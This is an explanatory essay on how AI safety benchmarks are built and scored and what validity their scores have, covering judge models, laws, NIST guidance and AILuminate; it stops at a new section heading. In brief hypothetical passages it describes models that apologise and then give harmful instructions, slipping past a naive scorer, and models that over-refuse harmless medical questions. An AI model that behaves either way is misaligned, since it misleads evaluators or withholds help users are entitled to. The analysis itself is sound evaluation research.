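# Imperfect AI safety benchmarks: why they are built, what their scores mean, and when they are worth using

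## What a safety benchmark is and what makes its score valid

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare how often AI models behave unsafely. Most well-known ones test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A common design is to send the model requests for harmful help and count how often it complies. AI companies cite the results in the documents they publish with new models, and auditors and regulators increasingly rely on them too.

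Nobody can observe safety directly, just as psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly. Psychologists and educational researchers have long argued about what test scores mean, and people who study AI benchmarks have borrowed much of their vocabulary. The construct is the attribute that a tester wants a score to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that attribute.

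### From prompt to published score

A very small hypothetical benchmark, Refusal-10, contains ten requests that a chatbot should refuse, two each on fraud, weapons, drugs, invasion of privacy and hate. One is for an email that would trick a pensioner into giving up a bank password. These requests are the prompt set. The benchmark's author writes them, sends each one to a model and stores the responses.

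The responses then go to the scorer. The author could read all ten, but benchmarks with hundreds of prompts and dozens of models usually rely on a second language model as judge. The judge model receives the request, the response and written instructions to rate, from 1 to 5, how much practical help the response gives. The author treats a 4 or a 5 as unsafe. Suppose eight responses get a 1, a phishing email with the link left blank gets a 3, and full instructions for forging a prescription get a 5. One response in ten counts as unsafe, so the author publishes a score of 90%. If the author had also treated a 3 as unsafe, the score would have been 80%.

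Building a scorer therefore means choosing a judge model, its instructions, a scale and a threshold. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes those choices for five published benchmarks. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, which is a reason to expect them to count the same things.

| Benchmark | Judge model | Scale | What counts towards an unsafe score |
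|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | The response raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | How far the response complies with a request that breaks policy |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Yes or no | The response contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | The response does not refuse, and is specific and convincing |
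| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Yes or no | The response gives some level of answer |

The half-finished phishing email would almost certainly count as unsafe under the ForbiddenQuestions rule, and might well pass under JailbreakBench's.

Aggregation, the last step, turns ten verdicts into one number. A plain average gives a forged prescription the same weight as a hateful joke. It also hides which prompts a model failed. Two models can both score 80% when one complied with both fraud requests and the other with both weapons requests. Such a composite cannot show that one model is safer than another in any particular respect, but Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, accept that it can still rank models overall, which is enough for some purposes. Their example is the leaderboard HELM Safety, which averages first over the items in each of five datasets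 and then over the datasets.

### Four levels, and a way to go wrong between them

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe measurement as moving through four levels, adapting a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The first level is the background concept, which is everything that people might mean by a word. For Refusal-10 the word is "safety", which might cover refusing criminals, protecting private data, treating groups fairly and much else. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things one can observe. Refusal-10's might be that a model is safe to the extent that it withholds practical help when a user asks outright, in English, for help with an act that providers' policies forbid. The third is the measurement instrument, which applies the definition and here consists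 of the judge, its instructions, the threshold and the averaging rule. The fourth is the measurement itself, here the 90%.

Each step down, and the checking afterwards, can fail in its own way.

Systematization is the step of turning a word into a definition. Refusal-10's definition leaves out harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything, including a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, scores 100%. Wallach and colleagues describe a similar omission. A team that wants to measure text demeaning social groups might define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. A colleague could then point out that the definition misses common slurs, and people with disabilities could add that it also misses text calling them "inspirational".

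Operationalization, the building of the instrument, fails when the instrument doesn't match the definition. Refusal-10's definition concerns practical help, but if the judge's instructions count any response that opens with an apology as a refusal, a model can apologise, give the full recipe and still pass.

Application means running the instrument on actual data. Wallach and colleagues stress that a result generalises only to the population that the sample represents. Ten blunt requests do not represent ordinary users, who seldom ask for such things, or determined attackers, who reword a request until it works. A developer who wants to sample typical use of an unreleased model has no record of its use yet. Replaying conversations from an older system does not solve this problem, because what users type depends on the replies they have just received.

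The framework calls the checking stage interrogation. Suppose Refusal-10's author has two colleagues label the responses using the judge's instructions, finds that they agree with the judge 95% of the time, and concludes that the test is valid. The colleagues' labels contain the same mistake about apologies as the judge's, so the agreement can't reveal it.

Wallach and colleagues mainly object that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, give only broad definitions of a stereotype and depend on crowdworkers to apply them. The workers must use their own ideas, which may conflict, for instance on whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Writing the definition out separately also has a political benefit, because it gives policymakers and members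 of affected groups something they can argue with. Hardly anyone outside the field can argue with a judge's prompt and a scoring script.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. It is much easier to establish than validity, and easy to mistake for it.

Suppose Refusal-10 used a simple program as its judge, which marks a response as a refusal if it contains the words "I can't". Two models each take the test five times, with the randomness in their output switched off. Model A scores 9 out of 10 every time, and Model B scores 6. Anyone who applies the rule by hand gets the same results, so reliability is perfect. But five of Model A's nine "refusals" say "I can't recommend this, but" and then give the instructions, so Model A withheld help only 4 times. Model B's six refusals are genuine,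 and in three of its four supposed failures it changed the subject without saying "I can't". Model B therefore withheld help 9 times, and the test consistently ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Steady results on the same ten prompts also don't show how the model would respond to ten different ones. If the prompts are a random draw from a large pool, a score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 60% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). A thousand prompts would narrow that range to about two percentage points on either side of the score, but would not correct errors in scoring responses that begin "I can't recommend this, but".

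Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, and Wallach and colleagues list seven sources of it. The checks in the right-hand column are examples for the invented test.

| Kind of validity | Question | A check on Refusal-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the instrument look reasonable? | Show the prompts and instructions to a colleague |
| Content | Does the definition cover what matters, and does the instrument follow it? | Ask fraud investigators which requests are missing; audit the scoring code |
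| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | Compare them with a different refusal test |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs? | See whether they merely track politeness |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm what researchers already know? | Test models whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed; they should score lower |
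| Predictive | Do the scores forecast related events outside the test? | Compare them with reports of misuse after release |
| Consequential | What follows from the measuring and from the use of the scores? | Watch whether developers make models refuse harmless medical questions |

Wallach and colleagues add that a test that passes these checks in one context needs to be checked again in a new one, and that higher stakes call for stronger evidence. They set no threshold for when a test is valid enough, and say there is no definitive answer.

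### Why agreement alone proves little

The demand for both convergent and discriminant evidence comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959). They observed that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. People's scores differ partly because people differ in the trait, and partly because they respond differently to questionnaires, raters or item formats. A single test cannot separate these two causes, and neither can two similar tests, which may agree only because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between measurements of a trait by maximally similar methods, and validity is agreement between measurements of it by maximally different methods.

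Their remedy is to measure several traits by several methods and tabulate every correlation. They then look for four things:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations exceed the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They also exceed the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is in use.

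The first is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three bear on discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed to meet them. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of one another's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. This suggests the ratings hardly measured courtesy as distinct from honesty.

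A test can also lack validity because its scores correlate too highly with tests of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test contained subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary with social content. These correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated more highly (0.31 to 0.48) with the matching subtest of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske found no support in the data for social intelligence as a separate dimension.

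Khan and Hadfield-Menell apply the same reasoning to AI, treating harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. A model's fraud score on one benchmark should agree with its fraud score on another, and should agree more closely with that than with its hate score on the first benchmark. If it doesn't, the fraud score mostly reflects the benchmark's prompt wording and judge instructions. As in the social intelligence case, a safety test that correlates with general ability as strongly as with other safety tests has not been shown to measure anything new.

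### What validity belongs to

So far "a valid test" and "a valid score" have passed as the same thing. Theorists disagree about whether either phrase makes sense.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defends the simplest view, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury. On this view, correlations with other tests are irrelevant, and researchers should instead study how the attribute produces the responses. Validity is then a yes-or-no property of a test, although it is usually described as a matter of degree.

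The rival view has had more influence on professional practice. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the joint standards of the main American educational and psychological associations, under which validity depends on how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Messick (1987) developed this position most fully in *Validity*, which holds that there is only one kind of validity, construct validity, and that justifying either the interpretation or the use of test scores takes both evidence and an appraisal of consequences. Messick's earlier report, *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), had separated the two, treating whether a test measures well as a question for psychometric evidence and whether to use it for a given purpose as an ethical question.

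*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turned the idea into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference between the responses and the final claim, then examines each one. For Refusal-10, the chain of claims might be that the model refused nine of these ten requests, that it would refuse about nine in ten similar requests, that it has a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that it is safe to offer to schools. Each claim is more useful than the one before it but needs more evidence. Kane adds that support for an interpretation does not by itself support a use built on it. A developer who only wants to know whether this week's version refuses more than last week's needs evidence for just the early claims, while a school district choosing a product needs evidence for the whole chain.

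The two views have different implications for a concept like "safety". Someone who accepts Borsboom's view has to ask whether a single property of a model, its safety, makes it refuse fraudsters, protect private data and avoid slurs. There may be no such property, and safety could instead be an index like the cost of living, which statisticians calculate from rents and bread prices without assuming that one hidden quantity drives them all. In that case no test of safety as such can be valid, and it makes more sense to test narrower dispositions. Stewart and colleagues reason this way and propose "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, as a plausible candidate because an identifiable training process produces it. They predict that if this tendency alone drives the responses, two models with equal refusal ability should have the same chance of passing any given item,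 whichever company built them.

Someone who follows Messick or Kane can still call an index valid, provided that its publisher states what the score means and what it is for. The same index can be good for one decision and useless for another. Consequences also affect the judgement, including the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). This approach is more practical, but if bad consequences count against validity, an accurate test can look invalid merely because somebody misused it. Kane answers that rejecting a use need not discredit the underlying interpretation. Borsboom's question remains, however, because even an index with a well-argued use cannot support the claim that one model has more of some property called safety, which is how most readers will interpret a leaderboard.

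### Why safety is harder to measure than capability

Capability tests also have validity problems. Wallach and colleagues point out that "mathematical reasoning" is a contested idea, and that two well-known mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, are based on different conceptions of it. But people who disagree about what a mathematics score means can usually still agree on whether a given answer is correct. With safety, people can also disagree about how to label a single response. Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that in many cases no objective label exists for whether a response is unsafe, and a judge has to infer harm from signs such as compliance or actionable detail.

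Part of the reason is that calling something "unsafe" means judging that it should not happen. People with different politics will disagree about which campaign messages or offensive jokes are unsafe, and data about the model can't settle that disagreement. Using a company's usage policy as the standard makes scoring more consistent, but it doesn't show that the policy is right.

Whether a response is safe also depends on context. The same response giving the lethal dose of a common painkiller may be useful to a nurse and dangerous if given to a poisoner. Wallach and colleagues mention that a filter for demeaning text may suppress replies to people from the groups it should protect when they ask for advice on writing about their own lives. A benchmark of isolated prompts leaves out most of the information a careful person would want before judging a response.

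One correct proof is enough to show that a model can produce it, but no number of refusals can show that a model will always refuse. If a model refuses ten out of ten random requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because even at that rate it would refuse all ten about one time in twenty. Three hundred refusals out of three hundred lower that limit to about 1%, which still allows ten thousand failures across a million such requests. These figures assume that requests are random, but an attacker chooses them and can keep trying.

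*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and compared the public evidence on ten leading models. It found no multidimensional safety protocol that developers applied consistently across those models. Organisations differed in their assumed attackers, the number of attempts allowed, the judges and how they reported results, so a 90% score from one company may not be comparable to a 90% score from another.

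## Where the demand for numbers comes from: laws, standards and sales

A law could end much of this inconsistency by naming a test and a pass mark, as governments do for car exhausts. No major law or agreement on advanced AI does this for safety. Most require developers to evaluate their models but let the developers choose the tests and decide which results are acceptable. The demand for one comparable number comes mainly from buyers, the industry bodies that serve them, and researchers who want to interest others in a problem.

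### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread across the EU's market or society. Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", established by technical methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also decide to put a model in this class. The article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use to measure capability or what score a model must reach.

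The law does set one number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers plan their computing so far ahead that they should know before training ends whether they will pass this limit. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting it or learning that they have. They may then contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The figure is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures only the computation used in training, and two models trained with the same amount can respond quite differently to a request for help with a fraud.

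*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Recital 114* adds that this should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market. Neither passage sets a pass mark, so a provider whose model misbehaves in a third of the attacks has still carried out the evaluation, though it then has a separate duty to reduce the risk.

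The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the Act's detail. Signing it is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk and to justify the tier they will accept, so the provider still sets the limit. The chapter is stricter about the quality of tests, and makes the most explicit demand for validity in any of these texts. Its third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Roughly, the result must not be caused by flaws in how the test was run, must hold in conditions outside the test, and must be the same when somebody else repeats the work.

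California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it does not set a corresponding test result. Developers may use several tiers of threshold and define them by judgement.

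At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have no legal force. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to check whether a model has crossed them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Under the commitments, thresholds can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, but it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. This pushes companies towards measurable thresholds without requiring a score.

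The American federal arrangements are harder to judge because the government has kept much of the detail secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore cannot know whether the framework contains numerical thresholds.

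A second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. These controls concern a company's procedures, which an auditor can check without any safety score. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the remaining problem of how to make sure that an outside evaluator's access leads to useful results.

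| Text | What developers must do | Numbers in the text | Who sets the limit for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate, attack-test and reduce systemic risk | 10²⁵ training operations | The provider, with reasons |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and summarise results | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue; 50 casualties or $1 billion damage | The developer |
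| Seoul commitments | Set thresholds and stay below them | None for risk | The company |
| White House accord | Form safety teams and hire auditors | No public safety score | Standards for internal controls due January 2027 |

### What NIST treats as good evidence

Where laws leave the choice of test open, developers and auditors look for guidance. Much of it is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. NIST's centre for AI standards was renamed in autumn 2026, and its initials changed from CAISI to CAISSI. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the centre's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

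NIST's main response so far is a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the draft on 30 January and invited comments until 31 March. In July the International Network, a group of AI evaluation bodies from nine countries and the EU, still linked to the January draft, and NIST had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

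In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, they should then document whether a benchmark measures this directly or by proxy. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less suited to subjective or changing tasks. Judging whether a reply about medication would endanger a particular reader is highly subjective and changeable.

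The Network's own guidance, written for outside evaluators, goes further on construct validity. It tells them to:

- give a precise definition of what they are measuring and list what it excludes;
- connect the tasks and the metric to that definition;
- compare the benchmark with others that address similar things;
- read through test items by hand where they can;
- validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

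Refusal-10 would have had trouble at the second step, because its definition concerned practical help but its judge counted apologies. The document also warns that deciding to automate a test can distort it, by favouring what a machine can score easily over what the evaluator cares about.

The Network's advice deals mainly with capability evaluations. It leaves out refusal testing, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which are the core of most safety benchmarks. It also leaves out how to interpret results. The advice still makes sense for a refusal test, but an auditor will not find official guidance there on what a 90% refusal rate means.

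*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out a different gap in the draft. The draft concentrates on capability, and the researchers urged NIST to make reliability a separate aim of evaluation. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, in more than 500 benchmark runs. Two agents can have the same average accuracy of 70% but differ in reliability. One might always fail the same three tasks in ten, so its owner can avoid using it for them, while the other might fail different tasks on each attempt, which leaves its owner with nothing to fix.

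They also point out that accuracy counts a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each. They propose running each task several times, rewording the instructions, and reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. Repeated runs cost more, and none of these steps would show that a test measures the right thing, but reporting severity would fix one fault of plain averaging.

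NIST's completed companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), explains that people often use one percentage for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Model A scored 9 out of 10 on Refusal-10 every time, so its benchmark accuracy was 90% with no uncertainty. The wide margin around that score applies to its generalized accuracy.

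The report estimates the second quantity with generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields. A simple model of this kind can take the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, a is the ability of the language model and d is the difficulty of the question. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so the estimate allows for the questions that the benchmark might have contained but didn't. NIST tried its approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that it usually gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods, at the price of more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark and not on the wider population. A buyer who picks the higher scorer of such a pair has no good reason to expect it to do better on new questions.

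The same analysis separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but they answered each question about simple tables more consistently than each question about formal logic. All three benchmarks in the report test knowledge or reasoning. The method would also work for safety scores if the scorer's judgments are correct, but a statistical model of this kind cannot establish that they are.

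NIST also began a blind-testing programme in July. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to withhold the data from developers so that they can't train on them, to run every model on the same tasks with the same metrics, and to publish measures of uncertainty with each score. These steps address contamination and comparability. Data providers supply both the dataset and a "meaningful task", and the road map doesn't require any further check that the task measures what its name suggests. The first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The programme has so far not produced anything like a general safety score, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results.

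Two other NIST drafts move away from fixed benchmarks altogether. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation puts a system through a set of "events", which produce data on the concepts it cares about. The evidence of validity is how well those concepts fit the organisation's purpose, and two organisations that follow the method may get results that can't be compared. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, concerns how much a system adds to what people could already do. Studies of this kind usually compare people who have the system with people who don't. They come closer to measuring the harm that policymakers worry about than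 a refusal rate does, but they cost far more. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

### AILuminate and the market for a grade

A company that wants to put a chatbot on its website has more use for knowing whether the chatbot is about as safe as competing products than for a confidence interval from a mixed model. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its tests of computing speed, built AILuminate for that sort of customer. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh et al., 2025) describes the design.

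The benchmark covers twelve hazards: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in English. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. A group of language models scores the responses by judging whether each one violates a written standard, which has separate rules for each hazard.

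MLCommons then turns the share of violating responses into one of five grades. All but the highest depend on comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of well-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, small by current standards. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference system violated the standard on 2% of prompts, a figure chosen only for illustration.

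| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference is at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

To be graded Excellent, a product must have fewer than twelve violations on a hidden set of 12,000 prompts. Good means it is roughly as safe as a decent small model, which may not be safe enough for a bank or a school. If MLCommons replaced its reference with a safer one, a product could drop from Good to Fair without any change in its behaviour. One practical advantage of a relative scale is that nobody has to defend accepting a 3% rate of bad answers but rejecting 3.1%.

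An earlier paper on the project, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* by Vidgen and colleagues (2024), names three audiences: companies that provide models, companies that build products with them, and standards makers and regulators. It also warns that the test has only negative predictive power, which means that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one does not show that a system is safe. A grade called Excellent suggests that the system is safe, and the readers most likely to rely on the grade are those who lack the expertise to check what it is based on. MLCommons' members also include firms that sell models, so these firms help produce the test that buyers use to judge them.

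Smith reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to support decisions on buying and deploying AI, particularly when time or resources are short. This is evidence of a market for scores in general, but not of how many buyers choose a product by its safety grade. A developer may want the grade for its marketing whether or not it affects purchases.

### How one company decides whether a model is dangerous

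The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both rely on thresholds that companies set for themselves. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, shows how a company can apply one. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If Anthropic had decided that it could, the policy would have required stronger protections.

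Anthropic had prepared automated tests with numerical limits for this purpose. In one, the model had to speed up code that trains AI systems. A 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of an expert's work, and the model reached 427-fold when run with a new set of tools. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the danger threshold, because the limits were designed only to rule danger out when scores fell below them. A higher score meant that the company needed other evidence. The card states that the model had saturated most of these tests and that they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

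The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace such a researcher even after three months of improvements to its tools, three thought it likely after such improvements, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with the other five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this. Each of them then either explained that they had meant an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic about the model. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

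The employees knew the work and had used the model, so this may well have been better evidence than the speed test. But they worked for the company whose release depended on the answer, and the follow-up went only to people whose first answer pointed to danger. If Anthropic had questioned the other eleven as closely, some of them might have changed their answers in the other direction. The number marked the point where the formal test stopped being useful, and the decision then rested on judgement.

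### Why officials like numbers, and why they may be right to

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gives the best-known explanation of why institutions turn to numbers. He argues that they do so less because numbers are accurate than because outsiders distrust the institutions' judgement. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An official who follows a published rule can tell a hostile politician that anyone else would have reached the same answer.

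Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to show that the benefits of its dams and flood works exceeded their costs. Rival agencies, railways and electricity companies attacked its figures, and the disputes pushed the government towards ever stricter rules of calculation. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they could keep more of their discretion because they belonged to a secure elite. British actuaries in the nineteenth century resisted fixed formulas for judging whether an insurance company was sound, and told Parliament that such judgments took the skill of an experienced professional.

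Porter's theory predicts that people under suspicion will adopt numbers, while people with secure authority will keep their discretion. AI fits this only in part. The EU's computing limit looks like Porter's kind of rule, since it spares the Commission from defending a separate judgement about every large model. AILuminate, with its hidden prompts and neutral-sounding consortium, also fits, because buyers have little reason to believe a seller's own assurance. But Anthropic turned to a staff survey when it had no more numbers to rely on, even though its judgement about its own products is an obvious target for suspicion. Secret federal metrics also do little to reassure the public, although they could protect officials in arguments inside the government.

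Convenience may also matter more than distrust. NIST's announcement recommends automated benchmarks for organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources. A school district with a month to choose among ten chatbots may use a leaderboard to save time, even if it trusts every vendor.

Porter's account explains why institutions might want numbers, but it doesn't settle whether the numbers are bad for them. A fixed procedure that protects officials can also protect everyone else, because it makes it harder to favour a friend. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) argues that without well-designed evaluations, governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. A developer can always find a conversation in which its model behaved well, but it has less room to select if it must publish results on 1,000 prompts that somebody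 else chose.

A shared test also lets outsiders catch mistakes. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* recounts how researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed conflicting scores for the same Llama model on MMLU, a general knowledge test. After a long investigation, they traced the difference to the software that ran the test. This is usually, and rightly, seen as an embarrassment for benchmarks, but two testers who had only written down their impressions would not have found the discrepancy. IBM Research still considers benchmarks the industry's best tool for tracking progress. The episode is a good argument for publishing results in a form that others can check, but it gives no reason to trust a score that nobody has checked.

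Benchmarks can also direct research. *Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety post that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside began drafting in 2022, argues that anyone who wants machine-learning researchers to work on a neglected problem has to give them a metric. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend a few thousand test examples, enough to detect an improvement of one percentage point, and a starting score low enough to show that there is work to do. Above all, they advise designers to report as few numbers as possible. They call resistance to an overall average "a very bad idea". They argue that researchers are much more likely to use a benchmark with a single score, and that nobody can remember a dozen slightly different figures.

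This is probably good advice for getting a benchmark adopted, and it helps explain why so many safety tests end in one percentage. It is weaker advice on measurement, because buyers also like the convenience of a single average but need to know what kind of request a model failed on. The post also advises against using human raters for scoring, because they are expensive and because relying on them suggests that nobody has defined good performance. In safety, often nobody has, and removing the raters does not supply a definition. NIST's draft sensibly suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside the total, which would give researchers a headline figure and let careful buyers look up the results on, say, weapons questions.

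### Did this demand create the benchmarks?

If a sponsor chose a benchmark's subject, or someone derived its design from a legal text, that is evidence that the benchmark was built because regulators or customers asked for numbers. A mention of regulation in a paper's introduction is weaker evidence, because researchers have good reason to make their work sound relevant.

DualChem meets the stricter standard. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with NIST's centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which areas of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers people could use for good or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 models on it and found that they answered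 most of the questions even when they identified the possible misuse, and that their refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. Government demand determined the subject, but supply also played a part. Scale's head of policy said the idea for the partnership grew out of the company's own dealings with the centre, and that the company could "easily" build such tests for other domains.

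AILuminate also qualifies, since its builders designed the grades for buyers and standards makers from the start. So does COMPL-AI, which Guldimann and colleagues published in 2024 as a technical interpretation of the EU AI Act. They translated the Act's principles into technical requirements and then into tests. The law led them to assemble the suite, but they took most of the tests from existing benchmarks that other researchers had built for other reasons.

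AIR-Bench 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, took its risk categories from government regulations and company policies, so these texts shaped its content without a regulator having to order the benchmark. For WMDP, a 2024 test of knowledge relevant to weapons, Li and colleagues cited an American executive order on AI and the evaluations that governments were developing. They also wanted a public test for methods that remove dangerous knowledge from models, which is an ordinary research aim.

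Several of the best-known refusal tests came from problems in the research literature. JailbreakBench was built to compare chatbot attacks whose inventors had all measured success differently. StrongREJECT came from a suspicion that published attacks worked less well than claimed, because lenient scorers counted useless answers as successes. RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily models produce abusive text, appeared in 2020, before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act.

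Demand from laws and buyers explains some recent benchmarks and much of how older ones are presented, but not how safety benchmarking began. Companies indirectly influenced even JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, whose harm categories came from company usage policies. A test that a researcher made to compare two attacks can later appear in a compliance report as evidence that a product is safe. That is a much larger claim than the test was made to support, even if its prompts and scorer are unchanged.

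## What people who build and use benchmarks say

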